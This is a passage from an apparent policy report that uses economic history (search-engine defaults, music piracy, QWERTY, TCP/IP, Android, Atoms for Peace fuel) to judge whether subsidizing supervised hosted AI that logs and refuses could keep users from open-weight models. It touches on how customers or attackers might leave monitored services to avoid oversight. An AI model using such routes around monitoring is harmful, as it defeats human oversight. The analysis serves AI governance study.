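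Comparing the groups suggests that inattention plays a somewhat smaller role. People who accepted the bonus and met its conditions had to choose a search engine, unlike those in the default-change group, and Bing's share among them at the end was 11 points lower, at 35%. The comparison is rough, because the bonus group had used Bing for longer and different people had accepted each offer. Allcott and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results and estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their default, and that the effort of switching hardly matters to the others.

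The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people they were paying by reversing the order of the results on each page. These users gave Bing lower ratings, but its share fell by only 3.4 points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data would also fit a fall of as much as 9 points. This is mildly encouraging for a supervised service that is a little worse than its rivals, although a refused request is a bigger nuisance than a badly ordered page.

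Defaults can move far more people than choice screens, but they can also leave users worse off. In the researchers' simulations, a choice screen on Google's Chrome browser added 1.3 points to Bing's market share. Making Bing the default on every browser added 39 points but left consumers worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many of them strongly preferred Google and didn't switch back. Making Bing the default at first and offering a choice later took 15 points from Google and left consumers about as well off as before. A government that wanted people to try supervised AI could do the same, provided the supervised product is good enough that people who try it keep using it.

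In a firm, the people who use an AI system usually don't choose its supplier. The buyer who does choose it compares prices, reads the contract and is unlikely to forget that an alternative exists, so the 34% estimate probably has little relevance to buyers. Employees mostly use what the IT department has installed. Allcott and colleagues think that few participants signed up on computers managed by an employer, and that their study may therefore underestimate the effect of such defaults. A subsidy that persuades one buyer could thus bring in thousands of users, but the provider would lose them all if the buyer changed supplier. Defaults have even less effect on software that picks a model for each request by price and quality than on buyers.

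Google and Bing can both see what their users search for, so participants in this experiment weren't choosing whether to be watched. The finding about experience still applies to unsupervised AI. If a third of people keep a search engine they had to be paid to try, some customers who try an open model while a hosted service is down will presumably keep it when the service comes back.

### When a cheap legal option disappears

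The American television network NBC accidentally ran something close to that experiment. It sold its programs through Apple's iTunes store, where it reportedly supplied 40% of the video. NBC wanted to vary its prices, but Apple insisted on a single price for nearly all episodes, and the programs came off the store on December 1, 2007. People could still download them free, though illegally, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

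In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010), Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues counted downloads listed on Mininova, then the most popular BitTorrent site, for two weeks before and two weeks after NBC's episodes were removed from iTunes. For comparison, they used older episodes from ABC, CBS and Fox, which had stayed on iTunes. Piracy of NBC's episodes rose by 11.4% more than piracy of the others (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 19.4%). That was about 48,000 extra downloads a day, while iTunes had been selling about 23,000 NBC episodes a day.

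Danaher and colleagues suggest that 23,000 lost sales produced 48,000 pirated downloads because viewers have to overcome the obstacles to piracy only once. A viewer has to learn how BitTorrent works, or get over a moral objection, but after that another episode is almost free, so they download more than they used to buy. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the true increase in downloads may have been smaller than the lost sales, in which case the data would not require this explanation.

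The researchers could not observe individual viewers, but the types of program suggest who switched to piracy. Piracy rose by more than 20% for comedy and science fiction and by about 11% for action, but hardly changed for drama. Younger people watch more of the first three genres and also pirate more, so the viewers who switched were probably young and had less to learn about how to pirate.

The removal also improved the illegal alternative. In the next two weeks, 147 older NBC episodes appeared on Mininova for the first time, including whole seasons of *Xena: Warrior Princess*, but none from the other networks did. File sharing works only when enough people want the same file, and the removal had increased demand for pirated copies of NBC's shows. If an AI provider cuts off customers, their demand could similarly give others a reason to improve and host an open model.

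After NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its programs fell by 7.7% relative to the other networks. Danaher and colleagues took this as a sign that viewers who had learned to pirate were slow to come back. The evidence is weak because a new television season was starting, which made the numbers erratic, and the estimate is compatible with none of those viewers coming back or with all of them doing so.

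A firm that leaves a hosted AI service to run its own model also has a fixed cost, but a much larger one, because it needs hardware and people to operate it. Firms should therefore be slower to leave than television viewers, and slower to return once they have paid. A firm with an open model on standby has already paid most of that cost. AI companies later withdrew their services in some cases, which tested how quickly customers would leave.

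When NBC's programs left iTunes, sales of its DVDs on Amazon did not measurably change. Viewers who had been downloading wanted another download, and there was no other large legal download store. An AI customer who loses one hosted model can often buy another from a different supervised provider, so AI customers are more likely to stay with supervised services than NBC's viewers were to stay with legal downloads.

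### When a cheap legal option arrives

Spotify is the more hopeful precedent because it drew people away from piracy without closing the pirate sites. By early 2015 it had 60 million users. A quarter of them paid $10 a month, and the rest listened free with advertisements. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, compared Spotify's growth in 21 countries between April and December 2013 with unpaid music downloads in each. After controlling for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same week, they estimated that 47 additional streams replaced one unpaid download.

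Spotify paid rights holders about 0.7 cents per stream, or about 33 cents for each pirated track it replaced. This was less than the price of a track, but Spotify also attracted people who had been buying music. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that 137 streams replaced one paid download. Those streams earned rights holders about 96 cents, while the lost sale would have earned them about 82. The music industry therefore roughly broke even and had less piracy, without any subsidy from outside the market.

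The exact rate is much less certain than the direction. Aguiar and Waldfogel had figures only for each country's 50 most-streamed songs and scaled these up to estimate total use. They also had to assume that Spotify grew because it was new, and not because people in some countries had become more interested in music. When they compared individual artists instead of countries, they found the opposite pattern, with more-streamed artists also pirated more, probably because they were popular. Their estimate for paid sales rose from 43 streams per lost sale, using 2013 data, to 137, using American data up to March 2015. The piracy estimate uses only 2013 data and might have changed as much with more.

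In the published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), Aguiar and Waldfogel studied several streaming services together. They could not separate the services' effects on sales, but found that streaming reduced piracy.

National totals don't show which listeners moved, but Aguiar and Waldfogel offer a model of who should. In the model, a listener pirates a song if the inconvenience, guilt and other non-monetary drawbacks matter less to them than both the song's price and its value to them. Someone who buys some songs and pirates others can gain a lot from a subscription that covers everything. Someone who finds piracy effortless and feels no guilt already has all the music free and will not pay for a subscription at any price. The free version of Spotify may have won over some of these people, but this can't be confirmed from the data.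 Aguiar and Waldfogel also suggest that a price of $25 a month could send users back to piracy, so any switch might not be permanent.

This precedent fits AI badly in two ways. Spotify's customers could play another song without paying more, whereas firms usually pay for AI by the token, so the more they use it, the more reason they have to look for something cheaper. A flat fee would be closer to Spotify's model, but the provider would then bear the cost of the heaviest users. Music piracy was also illegal, while downloading an open model is generally lawful under the strategy considered here, so a hosted AI service can't rely on the guilt and fear of punishment that helped Spotify. Its advantage has to come from the trouble and expense of running a model oneself, and a firm that already has the engineers and machines faces little of either, much like a listener who finds piracy effortless.

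## Standards wars and free platforms

Contests between lawful technologies are a closer match for AI than piracy is, because downloading an open model is generally legal. Three well-known contests were over typewriter keyboards, computer networks and phone software. People were free to switch in all three, and economists, historians and regulators have since argued about why most of them did or didn't.

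### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of a market stuck with the wrong technology comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Latham Sholes had rearranged an alphabetical keyboard so that the metal arms carrying the letters would clash less often, and the gunmaker Remington took on his machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some rival machines had no such arms, and the home row of their keyboard held the letters DHIATENSOR, which are enough to write more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 their main makers began offering QWERTY too.

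David's explanation starts with touch typing, which typists first learned on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted to train on the machines that employers had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. Because retraining typists was getting more expensive while changing a machine's keys was getting cheaper, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David thought the same could happen wherever a system's parts have to match, the system gets cheaper to use as it spreads, and investments in it are hard to undo.

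David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong choice has held up badly. He pointed to the keyboard that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s, and to US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The Navy reported that output rose by about 74%, according to the Library of Congress (2023), but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) cites evidence that Dvorak, then a naval officer, ran the 1944 study and wrote it up himself. In a US government test of 20 typists, published in 1956, those using Dvorak's keyboard were less accurate, and the government kept QWERTY.

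Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The studies they trusted gave Dvorak's layout an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, too small to justify retraining. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, accepts their point about retraining but cites an ergonomist's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient. Puffert, who had been David's research assistant, also notes that they argued in reply to David that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was winning.

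Liebowitz and Margolis had a more general objection, which is in effect an argument for subsidies. The economist Brian Arthur had illustrated lock-in with two technologies that nobody owns, each of which becomes more valuable to new users as more people adopt it. Puffert reproduces Arthur's figures, some of which are below.

| Earlier users of the same technology | 0 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
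| **Value of A to the next user** | 10 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| **Value of B to the next user** | 4 | 10 | 19 | 31 |

The first user picks A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 4. That makes A more attractive to each later user, although nearly everyone would eventually have been better off with B. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that an owner could get B adopted by offering early discounts, as in Katz and Shapiro's model. In Arthur's example this would be cheap. The owner has to make up a difference of 6 for the first buyer and a little less for each one after that, until B has 20 users and is worth as much as an unused A. If the values rise steadily between the columns, the total comes to about 63. But if the owner waits until A has 90 users, the difference starts at 15 and takes 50 buyers to close, at a total cost of about 380. If AI had network effects this strong, a subsidy for supervised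 AI would likewise be cheaper before the open alternative had many users, but open models already have millions of downloads.

Galbraith and Kay have more recently revised the account of QWERTY's origin, after studying about 600 letters and other documents belonging to Sholes and his business partner. They argue that the layout was a deliberate and nearly optimal solution to the jamming problem, because it kept letters that often occur together off neighboring arms. In the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, they count 146 cases in which a typist would strike two neighboring arms in a row, compared with 2,358 for Dvorak's layout. They also believe that the inventors kept this principle as a trade secret, but the main evidence is that the letters hardly mention it.

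Galbraith and Kay also reject the lock-in story altogether, partly because anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software and very few people do. That argument is weaker, because free software spares people the cost of a new keyboard but not the effort of learning a new layout, which is the obstacle David emphasized. The existing layout suited a machine nobody has made for a century, and people still use it because they know it, so it is a fair example of lock-in. But the critics have shown that the market lost little by it, perhaps nothing and perhaps a tenth of typing efficiency.

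QWERTY is therefore evidence that habit can protect a technology against a slightly better rival, but weak evidence that it can do so against a much better or cheaper one. Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example of costly lock-in. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. The small wagons still remained in use until the state took over the railways and mines after the Second World War. The mines owned many of them, and the railways had to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, so no company could profit by starting alone. By contrast, a firm that moves to a cheaper AI model starts saving with its first request.

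The typists' habits also tied them to a layout, not to a manufacturer. Sholes's patent showed QWERTY in a drawing but did not claim it as an invention, so any company could use it. Habit is a similarly weak way for AI companies to keep customers. If programmers get used to one company's format for sending requests, another company that hosts open models can accept the same format, and the programmers can switch without changing their habits.

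### OSI and TCP/IP

Computers on different networks can exchange data only if they follow the same rules, or *protocols*. In the 1980s governments tried to settle which protocols computers would use, but the ones they chose lost. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* describes how the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a committee in 1977 to design Open Systems Interconnection, a complete set of protocols for any manufacturer's computers. ISO published the overall design in 1984. By then IBM and other leading computer companies had invested heavily in OSI, and governments across Europe, North America and Asia supported it.

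OSI's rival was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that the internet still uses. The US Department of Defense had funded TCP/IP's development, but in 1985 it accepted a recommendation to move to OSI. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government actively opposed adopting the internet, which they regarded as a non-standard American technology.

In 1988 the US government adopted a rule that, from August 15, 1990, required federal agencies to ask for OSI protocols whenever they bought network products with equivalent functions. But NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), a later edition of the rule, let agencies buy other protocols as well "for the indefinite future". Agency heads could also grant waivers if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cost it too much. An agency could therefore buy OSI products to satisfy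 the rule and still do its work on TCP/IP.

The trade guide Datapro (1991) still predicted that OSI would give federal users a newer and more capable set of standards. Three years later, a federal panel gave up on a single standard and advised agencies to consider cost, the equipment they already had and the products on the market (Federal Register 1994). In May 1995, the government dropped the OSI requirement, less than five years after it took effect, and NIST listed the internet's standards among the ones agencies could use.

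TCP/IP won largely because it already worked. In the early 1980s the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. OSI's designers were trying to satisfy everyone. Each standard had to pass through four steps, and delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting. When computer engineers and telephone engineers could not agree on how a network should carry data, the committee included both designs, which made OSI bigger and harder to build. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. When the government announced its review of the purchasing rule, NIST acknowledged that companies sold fewer products for OSI than for the internet protocols.

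TCP/IP was also free, while companies building OSI products had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO, one at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told IEEE Spectrum that a computing manager had to choose between an elaborate, expensive system and "something that's free, available, you just have to load it". People could also build on what existed without waiting for an international committee. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) attributes much of the growth to start-ups such as Cisco and 3Com, which sold equipment to large organizations that wanted to connect their computers right away. The internet engineer David Clark summed up the attitude in 1992 when he rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" in favor of "rough consensus and running code", according to *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006).

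These advantages reinforced each other. Chiappa (2013), commenting on IEEE Spectrum's account, thought it gave too little weight to TCP/IP's head start. Each new TCP/IP user gave others another reason to join. Network effects can work for a free technology even when no owner profits from it, if someone has paid to get it started.

The US government backed TCP/IP, so its success was not simply a free market defeating the state. ARPA also compelled adoption when it stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, the ARPANET, on January 1, 1983. Its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected. That order worked because ARPA ran the network and the replacement was ready. The OSI rule, by contrast, required agencies to buy OSI products when few were available. A government that wants its departments to use supervised AI could make the same mistake by requiring them to buy it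 before it does their work well.

ARPA got people to adopt TCP/IP by paying for software and letting others use it freely, but this meant giving up any power to decide who could use it. A subsidy for supervised AI has to achieve the same adoption without giving away the part that makes supervision possible.

Neither OSI nor TCP/IP corresponds fully to hosted AI models or to open weights. Like TCP/IP, open weights are free to download and need nobody's permission. But hosted models share TCP/IP's advantage of already working, since a new customer can start using one within minutes, while a large open model needs expensive hardware. People also didn't choose between OSI and TCP/IP to avoid being watched, so OSI's failure is evidence about the effects of price and convenience, not about whether people will leave a system to escape monitoring.

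### Android's free code and Google's services

Google gives away the core of Android, its phone operating system, but still controls most of the phones that use it. The core is open source, so any company can download the code, change it and sell phones that run the modified version, called a *fork*. Google keeps other parts to itself, including the Play Store, Maps, Gmail, YouTube and background services that many other companies' apps rely on for things like notifications and location. Phone makers must sign contracts with Google to get these.

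The European Commission examined three kinds of contract in an antitrust case that it decided in July 2018.

| Contract | What the phone maker received | What it agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| **App distribution** | The Play Store and other Google apps | Installing Google's search app and its Chrome browser as well |
| **Anti-fragmentation** | The right to license Google's apps | Not selling any device that ran a fork Google had not approved |
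| **Revenue sharing** | Part of Google's advertising income | Installing no rival search service on the devices covered |

The anti-fragmentation contract targeted forks and applied to every device a company sold, so a maker that tried a fork on a single model could lose Google's apps on all its others. The Commission found that the contract had stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork of Android. It ruled that Google had abused its dominant position and fined it €4.34 billion. In September 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision but rejected part of the case on revenue sharing, and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

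The Commission also had evidence that defaults affect which search engine people use. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, which came preinstalled. On Windows phones, where Microsoft's Bing was the default, Google's share was below 25%. The gap probably exaggerates the power of defaults, since people who bought a Windows phone may already have liked Microsoft's products more. Most Google users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept Google when they had to choose a search engine.

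Nearly every attempt to sell phones running a fork of Android outside China has failed. In 2012 the Taiwanese company Acer canceled the launch of a phone that used Alibaba's Aliyun system after Google objected that Aliyun was an incompatible version of Android. Amazon had no contract with Google forbidding such versions when it released its Fire Phone in 2014, and it had money, engineers and an app store. But the phone lacked Google's Play Store and many popular apps. Within months Amazon recorded a $170 million loss, mostly on unsold phones and commitments to suppliers, and it stopped selling the phone the next year. Its cheap tablets did much better with the same software, presumably because people bought them mainly for Amazon's books and videos.

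The Fire Phone suggests that the missing apps were a bigger obstacle than the contracts, and events in Europe support this. After the Commission's decision, Google allowed makers that license its apps to sell forked phones in Europe as well. No fork has since won a large share of the European market. The European evidence is imperfect, because most manufacturers design phones for sale in many countries and Google changed its terms only in Europe. Still, phone makers were always free to copy Android, but they could not copy Google's services or the apps that other companies had built around them.

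### Huawei and HarmonyOS

In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, then the world's second-largest phone maker. Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei models. Huawei could still use Android's open code, which nobody could take back, but it could not depend on anything else from Google. That August it announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS.

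Huawei replaced Android gradually. The first phones with HarmonyOS, in 2021, still used Android's open code and ran Android apps, so customers could keep their apps. Huawei dropped both only in October 2024, with the release of HarmonyOS NEXT. By then it had many users to offer app developers. The research firm Counterpoint put HarmonyOS at 17% of smartphone sales in China in the first quarter of 2024, one point ahead of Apple's iOS, and at 4% worldwide. China buys roughly a quarter of the world's smartphones, so sales there account for nearly all of that 4%.

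Google's apps and services had kept people on its version of Android, as the difference between China and everywhere else shows. Google's Play Store was not available in China even before the restrictions, and Chinese phones came with local app stores, maps and payment services, so Huawei's customers there lost very little when Google withdrew. Customers in Europe lost services they used every day, and Huawei's sales there collapsed. The missing apps were not the only cause, because new restrictions in 2020 also cut Huawei off from advanced chips.

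Amazon and Huawei could both build a substitute, but only Huawei had a large home market where people already lived without Google. A company or country that loses access to hosted AI is better placed than Amazon was if it can get a good open model, which would do much of what the service did. It is worse placed if its staff depend on other things that come with the service.

| Case | What kept people there | Could a rival copy it? | Result |
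|---|---|---|---|
| **QWERTY** | Typists' skill | Yes, any manufacturer could use the layout | The layout lasted, but tied nobody to one company |
| **TCP/IP** | Free, working software and a growing network | Yes | Everyone adopted it, and its sponsor lost control |
| **Android outside China** | Google's services and the apps built around them | Not easily | Forks failed |
| **Android in China** | Little that Google supplied | Local companies already had | Huawei built its own system |

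Android is the encouraging case for supervised AI, because Google kept its hold for years over companies that could have taken the code and left. An AI company that wanted the same hold would need to offer more than cheap access to its model once an open model could give similar answers. It could offer private data, connections to other businesses' software, or a store of tools that work only with its service.

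Even that arrangement would leave a safety gap. Google needed leverage only over the companies that sell phones to the public, and it had that leverage because their customers wanted its apps. A few hobbyists running Android's code on their own did not matter to Google. But someone planning an attack with AI may want only the model itself, and could do without all the services that keep ordinary customers loyal.

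## Governments that made a controlled technology cheap: nuclear fuel, the Clipper chip and GPS

Unlike Google, which controls Android to make money, the US government gave up or spent money to control three technologies. It sold nuclear fuel cheaply to countries that admitted inspectors, promoted an encryption chip whose keys it would hold, and gave the world a navigation signal that it could make less accurate. The fuel program is the closest to the AI strategy, because the government tried to stop a dangerous capability from spreading by selling other countries the useful part of it.

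### Cheap fuel with inspectors attached

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3% or 4% U-235, and weapons need uranium enriched much further. A country with its own enrichment plant is therefore much closer to being able to build a bomb than one that only buys reactor fuel. The United States had built three large enrichment plants for its weapons program, so it could sell reactor fuel to other countries while keeping control of the plants.

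President Eisenhower proposed an exchange of this kind, called Atoms for Peace, in 1953, and Congress authorized it the next year. Until then the United States had tried to keep nuclear science secret. The government had negotiated 22 agreements by the end of 1955 and at one time had agreements with more than 40 countries, according to GAO's *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors.

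Customers promised not to use the material for weapons, and not to pass it on without permission. The United States could demand records and inspect sites. It could refuse to let a customer *reprocess* used fuel, which means separating out the plutonium, another bomb material. If a customer broke the terms, the United States could suspend the agreement and ask for everything back. Together these powers made the fuel a controllable option. In 1963 the United States began handing the inspections over to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations.

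The low price soon helped to defeat a rival European project. In 1955 France asked five of its neighbors to join it in building an enrichment plant, estimated to cost 50 billion francs. According to Deschamps's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*, experts from all six countries agreed in November 1955 that Europe urgently needed enriched uranium. Eisenhower offered the countries 20 tonnes of it in February 1956. In November 1956 his government cut its charge for uranium enriched to 20% from $25 to about $16 per gram of U-235. This was less than half the estimate for uranium from the European plant, but buyers had to let the United States monitor how they used the fuel. By May 1957 only France still wanted to start building.

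France's partners had other reasons to hesitate, since a plant that could make bomb material would have caused political trouble with Washington. But Deschamps treats the low price of fuel as decisive, because it meant the plant could never have paid for itself. Cheap fuel persuaded the five countries whose interests were mainly commercial, but not France, which wanted nuclear weapons as well as electricity. France tested a plutonium bomb in 1960 and built its own military enrichment plant during the 1960s.

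The United States could sell uranium enrichment cheaply because its military had already paid for the plants. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (Montange, 1986) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the plants, left part of the depreciation and interest on idle capacity out of its price. The AEC planned to charge customers for the whole investment only when they were using 75% of the capacity. In 1967 it announced a price of $26 per *separative work unit* (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment. When the AEC later proposed to include a profit, as a private company would, Congress changed the law in 1970 so that the AEC could recover only its costs.

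GAO told Congress that the $26 price was not a subsidy, but GAO's *Uranium Enrichment Pricing* later called the government's pricing policy a subsidy because a commercial supplier would have charged more. Either way, the United States had a monopoly and did not take a monopoly profit, and the AI strategy needs an owner that does the same.

The contracts were generous too. The United States usually agreed to fuel a reactor for up to 30 years, and the customer could ask for extra uranium with 180 days' notice. The light-water reactors that American companies sold also made it harder to switch suppliers, because they needed enriched uranium, whereas some other designs ran on natural uranium. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) reports that American companies won 86% of the non-communist world's reactor exports from 1970 to 1973, while the US government had a monopoly on enriching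 uranium for non-communist countries' reactors.

### How the monopoly ended

Customers began looking for other suppliers before the United States gave them a strong reason to. In the early 1970s France, West Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom signed enrichment contracts with the Soviet Union. The United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands formed a joint enrichment company, Urenco, in 1971, and France and several partners formed another, Eurodif, in 1973. According to GAO, many countries had become uneasy about depending on a single supplier, and the 1973 Arab oil embargo made them more so.

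The United States then made its own offer worse. Under a new contract introduced in 1973, a customer had to sign eight years before the first delivery, make an advance payment, and commit to paying for fixed quantities for ten years, whether or not it needed them. The AEC wanted firmer forecasts of demand and contracts that would suit the American companies it hoped would build the next enrichment plants.

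The new terms and the oil crisis set off a rush of orders that the plants could not fill. In a 1975 report to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, GAO gave the figures in terms of the reactors the AEC would have to keep supplied.

| | Megawatts of reactor capacity |
|---|---|
| **Contracts already signed, June 30, 1974** | 273,000 |
| **Requests waiting** | 91,000 |
| **Total demand** | 364,000 |
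| **Most the AEC thought it could supply** | 320,000 |
| **Shortfall** | 44,000 |

The AEC suspended new contracts in June 1974. In August it agreed to sign firm contracts for 33 foreign requests. For the other 45, it offered contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved plutonium as a reactor fuel. President Nixon promised that the United States would supply those customers even without that approval. The AEC then closed its order book, which stayed closed for almost four years.

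Foreign governments could also see that politics affected who got fuel. The AEC had told them for years that it served customers in the order they applied. In August it moved six firm contracts from Japan, giving two each to France and West Germany and one each to Spain and Puerto Rico, because keeping to that order would have given Western Europe only one of the 33 contracts it had requested. During the suspension it had also signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them.

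More uncertainty followed when Congress split up the AEC and its successor took much longer to license exports. In March 1978 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act set stricter conditions on exports and required the government to renegotiate its existing agreements to match. The act also committed the United States to being a reliable supplier, but customers had just seen the country change the rules on its own. This was the commitment problem from economic theory. As a partial remedy, new contracts included a clause, added at the customers' request, that let them leave without charge if the United States placed any further legal conditions on its exports.

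The European competitors, Urenco and Eurodif, already existed when the order book closed. This contradicts Montange, a lawyer who had advised uranium suppliers, who writes that the closure forced foreign governments to build their own plants. In March 1974, months before the closure, the AEC's Brussels office reported that Europeans had little interest in long-term American contracts. GAO attributed this partly to the progress of the two consortia and partly to European utilities' wish to stay free to buy from them. Europeans rushed to place orders only in June, when Urenco seemed to be running late and France had expanded its nuclear program because of the oil crisis.

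The United States did send customers to its new competitors in the years when they most needed them, and it may also have encouraged some later projects. Brazil had requests waiting when the United States closed its order book, and in 1975 it signed an agreement under which West Germany would help it build reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. This was worse for control than Urenco because it would put the sensitive equipment in a country that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

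### When the controlled fuel became the expensive one

In 1979 the United States still had contracts for about 71% of the enriched uranium that other countries needed, but its officials expected that share to fall to 43% by 1990. Its share of the world market, a different measure, was 60% in 1983, according to *Uranium Enrichment* (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. Bodde (1985), an official in the same office, told Congress two years later that it was 47%.

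By then American fuel was no longer cheap. Bodde gave prices of $135 per SWU for the United States, about $115 for Eurodif and about $90 for Urenco. A large reactor needs roughly 100,000 SWU a year, so a utility could save about $4.5 million a year by buying from Urenco.

The American plants lost customers for two main reasons. Urenco used centrifuges, which need only about 5% as much electricity as the older American process. Suppliers had also built far too many plants for a nuclear boom that never came. The big suppliers could produce 42 million SWU a year, while demand in 1983 was under 18 million. The American plants had high fixed costs and too few customers to share them, and the law still required the price to cover those costs. That rule had been meant to protect customers from a monopolist, but it now made them harder to win back. In the mid-1980s the Department of Energy, which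 had taken over the plants, tried to lower the price by writing off about $4 billion of its investment. GAO considered this illegal, and in 1985 a federal court declared the department's new contract invalid.

A lower price would have brought back only some of the customers. Bodde thought that many were committed to other suppliers and unlikely to buy American enrichment "at any price". By Bodde's estimate, price could still sway only about 20% of projected foreign and domestic demand, not counting some American utilities that had begun to buy from foreign suppliers. GAO's *Fair Value Pricing of Uranium Enrichment Services* suggested that new customers might care more about an assured supply than about price.

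AI customers can switch suppliers more easily than buyers of nuclear fuel could. Governments had invested in Urenco and Eurodif and promised to buy from them, whereas a company that moves to an open model can usually move back to a hosted one within days. A hosted provider that frightens its customers should therefore lose them faster than the AEC lost its own, but have a better chance of winning them back.

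### India and Pakistan

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States, and India separated it in its own plant. GAO notes that neither the reactor nor the plant was under IAEA safeguards. The suppliers had asked only for a promise of peaceful use. India said it had kept the promise because the explosion was meant for peaceful purposes such as mining, but neither Canada nor the United States accepted this.

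The test used no American enriched uranium, so India had not cheated the inspectors who tracked that fuel. The case resembles distillation in that India used help it had received on easier terms and the skills its scientists had gained in the process.

The United States did supply enriched uranium to another Indian site, the Tarapur power station, where inspectors had access. The 1978 act required customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and India refused. After several years of argument, the two governments agreed in 1982 that France would supply Tarapur instead. The United States lost the customer by using its control, but the IAEA continued to inspect Tarapur because its inspections did not depend on who sold the fuel. For AI, this is an argument for requiring all hosts to log and refuse, so that a customer who leaves one host is still supervised at the next.

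The spread of enrichment also gave people outside any fuel contract access to the technology. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He took centrifuge designs home with him, and Pakistan built its weapons program around them. In 1979 the United States announced that it would phase out military and economic aid to Pakistan because of its uninspected enrichment plant, but Pakistan continued and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan had started at the contractor before the United States changed its contracts or stopped taking new orders, so better treatment of customers in those years would not have prevented this, though keeping the price low enough to delay any European plant by another decade might have.

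GAO thought the end of the monopoly had some benefits. Several suppliers gave customers more security than a single supplier had, so a country had less excuse for building its own plant. A plant that several stable countries owned jointly was also harder for any one of them to misuse.

### The case that the offer slowed proliferation

In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By 1980, only six countries had acknowledged exploding a nuclear device. GAO's *Implementation and Impact of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978* (1981) adds that no other country had acknowledged a test since the act, that more countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that demand for enrichment and reprocessing technology had been lower than expected. But three years is a short time to judge a law, and the report also says that some countries were still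 trying to gain the ability to build a bomb. Elsewhere GAO called the act's results limited so far and recommended keeping its goals.

Sweden is perhaps the best case for the optimists. It had its own uranium and a secret weapons program. Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* explains that Sweden chose heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium, because it wanted to be self-sufficient and expected American export controls to make imports difficult. *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin*, a study for Sweden's nuclear safety authority, says the United States wanted to discourage Sweden from exploiting its own uranium. Under Atoms for Peace, Swedish companies and research centers could buy enriched uranium and advanced equipment, and the AEC controlled the trade. By the mid-1960s Sweden had switched to light-water reactors. It gave up its weapons plans by the end of the decade, although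 by then it could have built a bomb within a few years.

The fuel was only part of the reason. Besides US policy, Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010) lists growing public opposition to nuclear weapons, conflict between the program's civilian and military goals, and stronger international norms.

South Korea's case came closer to a direct test of whether a customer would stay once the supplier used its power. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold a loan for a power reactor and hinted that it might also withdraw military protection. South Korea canceled the purchase in early 1976. US financing of AI exports might create leverage similar to the loan, but South Korea had far more to lose than cheap fuel, and no AI company can offer or withdraw military protection.

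The offer's effect on bombs is therefore hard to separate from the effects of alliances and treaties, but its effect on enrichment plants is clearer. Western Europe dropped its plan for a joint plant in 1957, largely because American uranium was cheaper, and did not form Urenco until 1971. For about 14 years, the low price probably kept most of the region's governments from trying to enrich uranium. A subsidy for hosted AI might be worthwhile even if it delayed the alternatives by only a fraction of that time. But the delay in Europe depended on the alternative being a very expensive plant that took at least five years to build, whereas anyone can download an open model today.

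### The Clipper chip

The customers for nuclear fuel were mostly governments and large utilities. The Clipper chip was a control built into telephones, and the US government tried to persuade ordinary businesses and citizens to use it.

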